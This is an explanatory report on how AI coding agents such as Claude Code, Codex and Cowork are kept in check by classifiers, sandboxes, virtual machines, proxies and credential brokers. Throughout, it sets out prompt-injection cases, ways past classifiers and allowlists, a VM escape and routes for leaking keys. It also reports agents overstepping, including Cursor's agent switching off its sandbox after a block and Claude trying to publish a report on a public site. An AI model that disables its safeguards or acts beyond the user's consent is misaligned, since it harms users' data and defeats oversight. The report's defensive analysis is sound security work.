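In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier decides on the user's behalf whether to block an action. To save time, Claude Code skips this check for file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the disk need the classifier's approval.

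The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same input again, reasoning step by step. The input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but leaves out the agent's explanations and the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the verdict, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address for validation. The classifier doesn't see the file, but it does see passwords going to an address the user didn't mention, which is reason enough to block the request. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent.

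Anthropic measured three kinds of error using 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Without it, the classifier would block one harmless action in twelve, and many users would probably go back to bypass mode. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

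In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly allowed an action, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has not found wording for the classifier's instructions that fixes this without causing more trouble elsewhere. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for important systems.

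Auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people do in practice. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 in the experiment (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, and let through only six that a tester had stopped. These commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the classifier to catch.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test of ambiguous requests, which deliberately placed things the user had authorised next to similar ones the user had not. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70%. This account is second-hand, and the test was built to be difficult, so the 81% doesn't apply to everyday use.

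Attackers also look for ways past the classifier. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. This cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% and also helped it catch attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Soon after auto mode became the default, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said got past it 80% of the time.

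Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the test is a poor measure of what auto mode adds. OpenAI's equivalent reviewer for Codex reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

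Li and colleagues tested what happens when the approving model fails. They replayed five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, to the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex. Both failed safely, blocking the action every time after one to three minutes of retries. The researchers were less satisfied with what the reviewers read. Codex's reviewer receives tool output and the agent's own justification, both of which an attacker may have influenced, and Codex stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Claude Code's reviewer receives less, but it still has to evaluate text that the agent wrote. Neither could pass Anderson's third test, because nobody can verify a language model's decisions in advance.

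Auto mode exempts file reads from its classifier's checks. An agent can therefore open a file of passwords with its reading tool, and the classifier checks only what the agent then tries to do with them. By then the passwords have reached the model provider and the transcript on the disk. Anthropic relies on blocking the next step. Since August 2026 it has listed sending secrets to outsiders among the actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. Auto mode also checks whether an upload would go to a public or a private project. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

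The ban on sending secrets should also help when someone tricks the user into typing the instruction, as in Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee. But a model still has to recognise the request as a leak, and in the earlier test it missed 5.7% of artificial leaks.

### Folder trust

Some permissions take effect before the agent requests anything. Once the user agrees to trust a project's folder, the harness loads the project's settings, including any hooks and helper programs.

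The trust question protects the user only if the harness waits for the answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's contents before the user had answered. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change, and Claude Code read the project's settings file during start-up and ran a hook from it before displaying the question. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration.

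A dispute in October 2026 concerned what users agree to when they accept. Several coding tools contain a browser so the agent can preview a web page it is building. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Forever Security found flaws in five of them. In OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a web page stored in a project could read the rest of the disk, which an ordinary browser doesn't allow.

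The attack began with a project that looked like a financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up, and the assistant offered a link to a page in the project. When the developer clicked the link, the page searched the disk in the background. Claude Desktop and VS Code limited pages to the project folder, but the limit didn't cover a background script that the page could start. Codex had no such limit. On the researchers' own machine, the page collected SSH keys, environment files and npm tokens and sent them out.

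Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports, saying the developer had chosen to trust the folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so everybody accepts the prompt and it provides "zero protection to the user".

The companies are partly right, because a trusted project can already run programs through its settings and set-up scripts, and those programs can read the same files. Weizman's wording is also too strong, since a user who declines avoids the danger. But agreeing to let an agent work on a project is not the same as agreeing to let a page in it read the whole disk. Anthropic doesn't seem fully convinced by its own argument, since it rejected Forever Security's report of 23 July but accepted a similar one that Noma Security filed a day later.

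OpenAI had not replied to the researchers, and neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix as of 29 October. GitHub and Cursor had repaired different flaws in their browsers. In GitHub's Copilot, a page could display a false web address above a fake login form. In Cursor, a page could hide a command that the agent then asked to run, and the user could approve it with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched off the sandbox and tried again, although the page had not instructed it to.

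### Privacy controls on macOS, Windows and Linux

Apple's macOS has its own permission prompts, which apply to whole applications rather than individual tools. When an application first tries to open the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, macOS prompts the user to allow or deny access and saves the answer. The kernel enforces the decision, so an agent cannot avoid it by switching from its file tool to the shell.

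A weak point in macOS privacy controls is that they normally attribute a command-line agent's actions to the application that started it, usually the terminal. If the user once allowed the terminal to read the Documents folder, an agent started there later can read it without another macOS prompt, and so can any script the agent runs. An agent installed as a desktop application has its own entry in the privacy settings, so the user can refuse it access without affecting the terminal.

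A macOS setting called Full Disk Access gives an application access to data that is otherwise protected, including the user's mail, messages, Safari history and backups. Some developers turn it on for the terminal because search and backup commands otherwise produce errors. Every agent they start from that terminal then has the same access. The setting doesn't override ordinary file permissions, so another user's private files normally remain inaccessible, but for most people the exposure of their own mail and messages would do more harm.

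Even with Full Disk Access off, macOS privacy controls cover the places where people keep personal documents but leave many credentials unprotected. SSH keys and cloud tokens usually sit in hidden folders directly inside the home folder, where any program the user starts can read them without a prompt. Users can protect their personal documents and mail by running agents from a separate terminal application without Full Disk Access and refusing its requests for access to personal folders, but they need other measures to protect keys and tokens.

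Windows and Linux offer even less protection by default. On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can read nearly everything in the user's folders. The prompt for administrator rights protects the system, not the user's documents. An optional feature, controlled folder access, stops unapproved programs from changing files in chosen folders, but not from reading or copying them. Linux controls file access mainly by user account. Some Linux applications come in packages that restrict what they can access, but a program started from the terminal normally has no such restrictions.

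A user account also does little to separate one running program from another. In their Linux containers, Li and colleagues found that a program could read the environment variables of another program run by the same user, including any keys in them. When they asked the agents to read such a secret, Codex printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent hid the value each time, but this was due to the model's behavior, as the harness would not have blocked the output.

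### Decisions for each task

All of these controls are hard to get right because whether an action should be allowed depends on the task. An agent adding a folder to the shell's search path needs to edit the shell's start-up file, but an agent correcting a typo in a README has no reason to touch it. A fixed rule that allows or blocks edits to that file will be wrong for one of these tasks.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) has a language model decide afresh for each task what to allow, but judging what programs do rather than what the agent asks for. Any program that wants to open a file, start another program or connect to a server has to make a system call, a request to the core of the operating system. AgentBouncer holds each relevant call until it has decided whether to allow it. This also catches harmful actions inside a tool. In one test, a tool checked code changes, as it claimed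 to, and then tried to delete a system file containing password data. Nothing in the agent's transcript looked wrong, but the deletion required a system call, which AgentBouncer blocked.

The deciding model receives the task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call. It assesses whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses unsafe access and requires higher confidence in the safety of access that seems less necessary.

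Having a model judge every call is impractical. A single coding task produced about 28,000 decisions, which would have taken the model 25 hours and cost $13. A list of 60 standing permissions, covering items such as system programs, settled almost 97% of them, and reusing earlier decisions settled nearly all the rest. The model then had to make only about eight decisions per task, which added 47 seconds and $0.0036.

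Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting the agent to carry them out: planted text, malicious tools, malicious scripts already on the machine, and code hidden in the project. They measured how often the attacks worked and, in separate runs without attacks, how often the agent completed its coding task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Coding tasks completed |
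|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| AgentSentinel, which stops programs after a harmful action | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| LlamaGuard, a model that judges tool calls | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's standing permissions alone | 0% | 8.24% |

LlamaGuard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. The fixed list in the last row blocked every attack, but also every attempt to save a change to the code. AgentSentinel often acted too late. In 24 attacks, the program responsible did its full damage before AgentSentinel could end it.

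The researchers tested one agent with attacks built from a public collection and did not adapt them to the defence. An attacker who knew how AgentBouncer works could plant text aimed at its model, which reads both the task and the agent's reasons. Attacks that placed text in the task description already succeeded twice as often as the others (14.12% against 7.06%).

AgentBouncer does well on Anderson's coverage test because every program has to use system calls. In the experiments, it ran outside the container that held the agent's tools, so the tools could not alter it. On a personal computer, the user would have to add rules to protect it. AgentBouncer falls short on the verification test for the same reason as auto mode.

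Most of the 36 successful attacks involved an access that looked harmless by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In one data-theft test, AgentBouncer let the malicious code read a security settings file in three of the four attack methods, but blocked every attempt to send the contents to an outside server.

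## Sandboxes and virtual machines

AgentBouncer decides whether to allow each access when a program attempts it. A sandbox also works at the level of system calls, but it applies limits set before the command started. No text in the model's input can change those limits, which makes a sandbox more predictable than a model's judgement. But a sandbox protects only what its limits cover. By default, Claude Code's and Codex's sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading, and several of Claude Code's tools run outside its sandbox.

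### How a sandbox confines a command

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out or refuses each request. To run a sandboxed command, the harness typically starts a small launcher that uses system calls to restrict its own process and then starts the command. The kernel applies the same restrictions to the command, any script it runs and any program that script starts, and none of them can lift the restrictions.

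A sandbox enforced by the kernel closes the gap that Li and colleagues found between the file tool and the shell, because the kernel blocks forbidden requests from any program.

On a Mac, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a part of macOS that checks each access against a list of rules. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the disk, where some folders are read-only and others are missing. An optional Linux filter on system calls also blocks local sockets, the connections through which programs on one computer exchange data. A command that can reach the socket that controls Docker, a program for running containers, can get around the sandbox by having Docker open files that the command itself is not allowed to open. This makes Docker a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example. Anthropic warns that access to the Docker socket amounts to access to the whole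 computer.

OpenAI found no suitable ready-made sandbox in Windows, so it built its own for Codex. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, this sandbox starts commands with reduced permissions, which every process they start inherits. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows unless the user installs it in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows.

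### What the sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxes differ in how much the confined program shares with the host, the computer it runs on. The more the program shares, the fewer safeguards have to fail before it can reach the rest of the computer.

| Boundary | What the program shares with the host | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The kernel, and every file the rules leave open | A gap in the rules exposes the files it covers. A flaw in the kernel can expose everything. |
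| Container with its own kernel layer (gVisor) | The kernel, but only through an extra program that handles most system calls itself | A flaw in the extra layer exposes the few system calls it passes on. The attacker usually needs another flaw to reach the host. |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and any folders the user or the product shares | A flaw in the guest's kernel exposes the guest. A flaw in the hypervisor, or too broad a share, exposes the host. |

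An ordinary container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, but it uses the host's kernel directly. gVisor adds a layer that handles most system calls in place of the host's kernel, so hostile code has much less of that kernel to attack. A virtual machine, or guest, has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates the guest from the host.

The order of the boundaries in the table does not guarantee their relative strength. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) rates containers below small virtual machines but leaves open where Seatbelt belongs. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces its rules, so how it compares with the others depends on which attacks the user expects. Mistakes in the surrounding software may matter more than the type of boundary. Anthropic reports that hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor have been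 dependable in its products, while a network filter that it wrote itself failed.

### Limits on reading and writing

The default limits of the two coding agents are similar, except that Codex's sandbox is on from the start and Claude Code's is off.

| | Claude Code, once the user turns the sandbox on | Codex, default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write | In the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added | In the project folder |
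| Commands can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | Files across the user's computer |
| Commands can connect | To sites the user has approved | Nowhere, until the user turns network access on |

The reading limit for Claude Code comes from the May 2026 version of its documentation. According to the version Anthropic published by October, users must still configure Claude Code to block the home folder. OpenAI says that Codex, in its default mode, can read files and edit within the workspace. The broader claim that Codex can read across the computer comes from Quantum Zeitgeist's account of an OpenAI engineer's explanation.

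Under these defaults, the sandbox in both products lets commands read an SSH key stored in the home folder, outside any project. If planted text gets the agent to run a command that displays the key, the user may not see a prompt in Claude Code's auto-allow mode, in which sandboxed commands run without approval. Once displayed, the key reaches the model provider and, with Claude Code, the transcript on disk.

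The sandbox stops the command from changing the key or sending it to a server the user hasn't approved. But the command can still save a copy in the project folder, and the user may later publish that copy along with the code. The command can also send the key to an approved site that accepts uploads.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) claims that sandboxing keeps a compromised Claude Code from stealing SSH keys. With the default settings, the claim depends on the network limit alone, because the file limit doesn't stop the agent from reading the keys. The article says a sandbox needs both limits, because an agent without a network limit can send out what it reads, and one without a file limit can alter the system to regain network access.

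Limits on writing mainly protect the sandbox itself. If a sandboxed command could edit the shell's startup file, it could add a command there, and the next terminal the user opened would run that command without restrictions. This is why Anthropic advises against letting sandboxed commands write to such files or to folders that hold programs.

Users can block an agent from reading keys, but they have to use the right setting. Under OpenAI's *Permissions*, a beta feature of Codex, a profile can deny access to the SSH folder. A custom profile can also start with access to only the project and the system files that common tools need, so the user doesn't have to list every secret. In Claude Code, a sandbox setting that denies reading applies to shell commands but not to the agent's own file-reading tool. A deny rule in the permission settings covers both, because Claude Code also adds these rules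 to the sandbox. Recent versions also have a single setting that keeps sandboxed commands out of the home folder but leaves the project readable.

Developers often use the same key to upload code to GitHub, so blocking it will make those uploads fail inside the sandbox, and the user will have to upload the code instead.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox restricts only shell commands and the processes they start, and the rest of the agent runs outside it. The University of Vermont tells its staff that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything.

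| What runs outside | What limits it instead |
|---|---|
| The agent's tools for reading, editing and writing files | Permission rules |
| Its tools for fetching web pages and searching | Permission rules |
| Hooks and local helper programs (MCP servers) | Nothing beyond the user's own account |
| Control of the screen and other applications | An approval prompt for each application |
| Commands the user has listed as exceptions | The ordinary approval process |

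A list of approved sites in the sandbox settings doesn't apply to the page-fetching tool. A local MCP server can read an SSH key even if the user has blocked both the shell and the file tool from reading it.

A shell command can also run outside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it outside, because some ordinary tools don't work inside it. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, the classifier approves or rejects the retry, and in bypass mode the command runs without a check. An allow rule that matches a command approves the retry too, so a user who has added such a rule for a download program has also allowed it to run without a sandbox. Users can turn off these retries with a setting called strict sandbox mode.

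If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Organisations that rely on the sandbox can set Claude Code to exit instead.

Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or another sandbox to put the file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same boundary. One option is Anthropic's free sandbox runtime, which applies the Seatbelt or bubblewrap rules to the entire process. This is closer to what many people probably expect from the built-in sandbox.

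### Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, depending on what the product must access and who uses it.

| Product | Where the model's code runs | Files on the user's computer within reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | None |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, in a sandbox if the user turns it on | Whatever the user can read, unless rules say otherwise |
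| Cowork, original version | A virtual machine on the user's computer, together with the agent loop | The chosen folder and a settings folder |
| Cowork, local sessions now | A virtual machine, with the agent loop and file tools outside it | Folders the user has connected |
| Cowork, cloud sessions | A temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | Connected folders, through the desktop app while it is running |

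Claude.ai runs code in a container that Anthropic discards after the session. That code doesn't put the user's computer at risk, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' data separate, but it also means the agent can't work directly on a project stored on the user's computer.

Claude Code needs access to the user's project files, and its users are mostly developers who can judge a shell command, so Anthropic launched it with approval prompts alone and added the sandbox after approval fatigue appeared. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This shows that the sandbox made Claude Code more convenient, but not that it made it more secure. Nobody counted how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, and some of the prompts it removed could have warned a user that a command was about to read a key. Fewer prompts may improve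 security indirectly, since someone who sees 16 instead of 100 can give each more attention. This benefit is probably modest, because Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to understand shell commands. In the original version, everything ran inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, while login credentials stayed on the host. Anthropic considered this stricter than Claude Code's design in one important respect, because Cowork had no process with the authority to run a command without restrictions. Claude Code has such a process outside its sandbox, and planted text or a careless click may cause it to use that authority.

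This design made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop onto the host so Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. It also moved local MCP servers there, partly because some have to work with other programs on the host. Anthropic says the change to the agent loop had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines the code Claude runs.

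According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions run code in a virtual machine but now read and write files and fetch web pages directly on the host. Permission checks in the application limit file access to connected folders, and a mistake in those checks would expose the user's files with no virtual machine in between. Anthropic warns about one such mistake, which involves symbolic links, small files that point to another file. If the application checks the path before it follows the link, a link inside an approved folder can lead to a file outside it.

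Users can limit the damage by connecting a folder as read-only, or by letting Claude change files but not delete them. The virtual machine that confines Claude also hides its activity from a company's security software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

### The July 2026 flaw in Cowork

The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could reach files far outside the folder the user had connected. The researchers connected a folder to a new session on a Mac and sent one short message. The agent broke out of its restrictions and read and wrote files elsewhere on the disk without triggering a permission prompt. It could reach anything the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

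Cowork had shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine, for both reading and writing, but only the administrator account inside the virtual machine could see it. A recently published flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let an ordinary account gain administrator rights and reach the disk without any failure in the hypervisor. Anthropic had described the user's chosen folder and a settings folder as the only parts of the host visible in the virtual machine, but this was true only while the agent remained an ordinary user.

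Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argues that fixing this one kernel flaw would not be enough because similar flaws regularly turn up in Linux. A more lasting fix would be to share only the connected folders with the virtual machine, so that even an agent with full control of it would find none of the user's other files there.

Anthropic closed the report as informative and didn't issue a fix. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but The Hacker News reported that people who still ran it locally remained exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been running local sessions. That group should be shrinking, because on individual plans only tasks that users started on their device before 6 October 2026 still run locally.

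The researchers sent the message themselves, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often planted text could make Claude do this. But the strongest type of boundary in the table gave little protection when the product shared too much through it. Moving to the cloud also has a drawback, because Anthropic's servers then process the agent's work, including any local files it opens.

### SideKernel

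Many people who use AI agents don't run them in a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people for *SideKernel*, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38%) ran them in a sandbox or on a separate machine. Another 35 had never done so, and 21 of those had never considered it. A third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxing is probably less common among ordinary users. People who had tried a sandbox complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work, and moving files in and out.

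SideKernel, which Prasakis developed as a course project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is meant to remove these obstacles on a Mac. It runs Claude Code in a microVM, a virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel, and shares only the folder in which the user starts it. If the agent needs another file, it can request a copy, and the user approves the request outside the virtual machine. A small program on the host adds Claude's login credentials to requests to Anthropic, so the agent doesn't need to hold the credentials. The user can also cut off all network access except the connection to Claude.

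For the SSH key, SideKernel is a clear improvement over the default sandboxes, because the key isn't in the virtual machine unless the user shares it. But a user who launches SideKernel in the home folder shares that whole folder, including the keys. The agent can also read, change or delete anything in the shared folder, so SideKernel doesn't protect an environment file inside the project.

Prasakis compared five sandboxes on 23 features, such as whether an image can be pasted into a session and whether installed programs survive a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a more mature free product, each had 19. The other three had 12. These scores count features and don't measure how well the sandboxes resist attacks. Prasakis wrote SideKernel, chose the features and did the scoring, and found nobody to test SideKernel independently in the time the project allowed.

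No one has measured SideKernel's protection or speed, and it hasn't had a formal security review. The case for its security rests on its design, which requires an attacker to defeat a separate kernel and a hypervisor to reach the host. The same argument applied to Cowork's design, which is a good reason to review SideKernel. SideKernel also works only with Claude Code, can't test native Mac applications because its virtual machine runs Linux, and can't block all internet access except to sites the user chooses.

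### Object-bound confinement

Other attacks can succeed even if the sandbox works perfectly. Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that many attacks on coding agents succeed because a check approves a name and a later step uses that name to find something else. In one published case, six coding assistants wrote to a file in the user's home folder through a symbolic link in the project. Their approval prompts showed the name of the link instead of the file that would change.

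Other attacks leave a file in the project for a program outside the sandbox to run. For example, a code editor may automatically run a task from that file when the developer opens the folder. The sandbox allows the agent to write the file because it is in the project, and the editor then runs the task with the developer's full rights.

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), confines the agent process as well as its commands. The agent can't open any project file itself. It sends each request to a separate program, the broker, which works in steps:

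1. It checks that the request comes from the right agent and isn't a repeat of an earlier one.
2. It follows any links to find the actual file, program or server.
3. It applies the rules to what it found, and asks the user if they require it.
4. It checks again that it is using the same object, and then carries out the request.

If a project file called "config.txt" is a link to the environment file, the user sees a request to read the environment file. Each approval covers one request for one object, can be used only once and expires after ten minutes. When the agent runs a program, ZTAC puts the program in a Seatbelt sandbox with the same or stricter rules.

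Commey tested the system with 74 scripted attacks, 46 ordinary operations and seven longer tasks. The command sandbox in the third row is modeled on those of deployed agents and allows reading everywhere but writing only in the project.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for approval | Operations completed | Longer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
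| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowed tools and a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC without a sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the command sandbox, because the imitation tested has no protection against forged requests, misused approvals or direct actions by the agent process. These account for 21 of the 56 attacks it failed to stop. Without them, the command sandbox failed to stop 35 of 53 attacks, and ZTAC still failed to stop two. The difference remains large, but it applies to an imitation with default reading rules, not to Claude Code or Codex themselves.

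Blocking the 14 attacks held for approval also depends on a careful user. If the user approved them all, up to 16 of the 74 attacks could succeed. ZTAC's prompts are more accurate than most because they name the real file. The 46 ordinary operations produced only eight prompts, but Commey didn't test how people respond to them.

Isolation adds little delay. A request that does no work takes 4 milliseconds, and starting a Python program takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8. At that rate, 500 starts would add about nine seconds to a session.

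Compatibility is a bigger problem. ZTAC forbids programs to start other programs, which many build tools need to do. The rule keeps a hidden process from changing files between the check and the use. The three failed tasks involved a build of this kind, a separate Python environment, and a shortcut for saving all changes to the code at once. Git also can't upload or download over the network. The prototype runs only on macOS, and Commey tested it with scripts instead of an actual agent, so a developer could run into further problems.

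Checks on objects are also hard to write correctly. While building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC. Seven were the kind of confusion between names and objects that ZTAC was designed to prevent. In one, a user approved reading a harmless certificate through a link. A script then pointed the link at the password file, and the approval still worked. Commey fixed all eight flaws, but new tests kept revealing more ways to disguise a file.

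In the two attacks that still succeeded, the agent sent an access key to a server that the rules allowed, once in encoded form and once in two halves.

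## Network limits, protected credentials and data-flow tracking

Both attacks that got past Commey's system put a key on a server that the rules allowed. Limits on file access can't protect a secret once an agent has read it. After that, it stays confidential only if nothing the agent controls can carry it to someone who shouldn't have it.

### Ways out of the computer

A local agent usually controls several channels that can carry data.

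| Channel | How it can carry a secret | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | In the address, or in the data that goes with it | Whoever runs the site |
| Name lookups | In the name that the computer asks about | Whoever runs the name server for that domain |
| Allowed services | As an upload to an account on the service | The owner of that account |
| Messages | In an email, a chat or a public comment | The recipient, or everyone who can read the page |
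| Code repositories | In a saved change or a published package | Everyone with access to the project |
| The model provider | In the model's input, as soon as the agent reads the file | The provider |

Name lookups are an easily overlooked way to leak data. Before a program can contact a site, the computer asks for the site's numerical address, and that request can reach a server the domain's owner runs. If the name contains a key, the owner receives it even if the program never connects to the site. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let planted text get Claude Code to leak keys this way without the user's approval. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025.

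The connection to the model provider has to stay open unless the model runs on the user's own computer. The user has accepted the provider as a recipient of their data, but other people also have accounts with that provider, which has proved to be a security risk.

### How a proxy with an allowlist works

The simplest network limit is to have no network, which is how Codex starts. But agents often need to download packages or read documentation, so many harnesses send traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf. The proxy has an allowlist, a list of sites that the agent may contact. A typical request goes through these steps:

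1. The sandbox blocks every network connection except the one to the proxy.
2. A command that needs a site sends the site's name to the proxy.
3. The proxy looks for the name on the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the request or the harness asks the user.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the address, opens the connection itself and passes data in both directions.

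Without a block on other connections, a program could bypass the proxy. The proxy must also handle name lookups, or a program could use them to send data out.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can identify the site a command contacts but can't read what the command sends. It can't distinguish between downloading a library from GitHub and publishing the user's tax return there. To inspect the content, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which works only if the programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate in place of the site's.

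### The Cowork leak of January 2026

Anthropic released Cowork with an allowlist. Willison (2026) explains that it was meant to protect users against prompt injection attacks that steal their data. Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes how it got files out despite the allowlist.

In the demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, then added a Word document disguised as a skill for analysing real estate. The document contained hidden instructions in tiny white text. When the user asked for an analysis, Claude read the document and followed its instructions to send the largest available file to Anthropic's Files API, which programs use to upload files to an Anthropic account. The document also supplied the attacker's API key for the upload.

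The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the allowlist. The file arrived in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. It contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve any step.

This demonstration used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time. In a second test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious technical guide. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model.

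Anthropic had known about the route for months. Johann Rehberger had found it in claude.ai, where Claude's code could by default reach only a short list of sites, mostly for downloading packages. In *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red in October 2025, he reports that each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes and that he used one to steal a user's earlier chat. The attack worked on his first try, but Claude then kept refusing, partly because a visible key looked suspicious, until he found a workaround. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later it said this had been a mistake and such leaks were in scope, but the route was still open when Cowork appeared.

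### What an allowed address permits

Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's eventual fix does roughly that. Each Cowork session gets its own limited-rights token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. A new proxy decrypts requests to Anthropic and passes only those that carry this token, so it rejects an upload that uses an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

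The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish the two kinds of request. An upload with the attacker's key looks the same as any customer's upload. Anthropic points out that the request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. However, an agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine, as in the July 2026 demonstration, might be able to tamper with a proxy running there.

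Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as granting a capability, having previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Allowing a site allows every function that anyone can reach through it, so allowing Anthropic's address also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. In the same way, allowing GitHub so that an agent can download code may also let it publish code, which is how the Nx malware got its data out. Rehberger suspected that other sites on claude.ai's default list had similar weaknesses.

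A narrower rule can specify the account, the function and the kind of request as well as the site. Someone has to write such rules for each service and update them when the service adds functions. The proxy that checks requests against these rules can also make errors, as Cowork's did in January.

### Credential brokers

Network limits restrict where a stolen key can be sent. A credential broker keeps the real key away from the agent. The agent holds a placeholder that looks like a key but grants no access, and a trusted program outside the sandbox inserts the real key into approved requests.

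The keys an agent itself uses are a tempting target. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker steal a developer's Anthropic key when the developer opened an untrusted project. If a broker had held the real key, the attacker would have stolen only a stand-in that was useless on any other computer. Cowork and SideKernel already keep the user's login outside the virtual machine for this reason.

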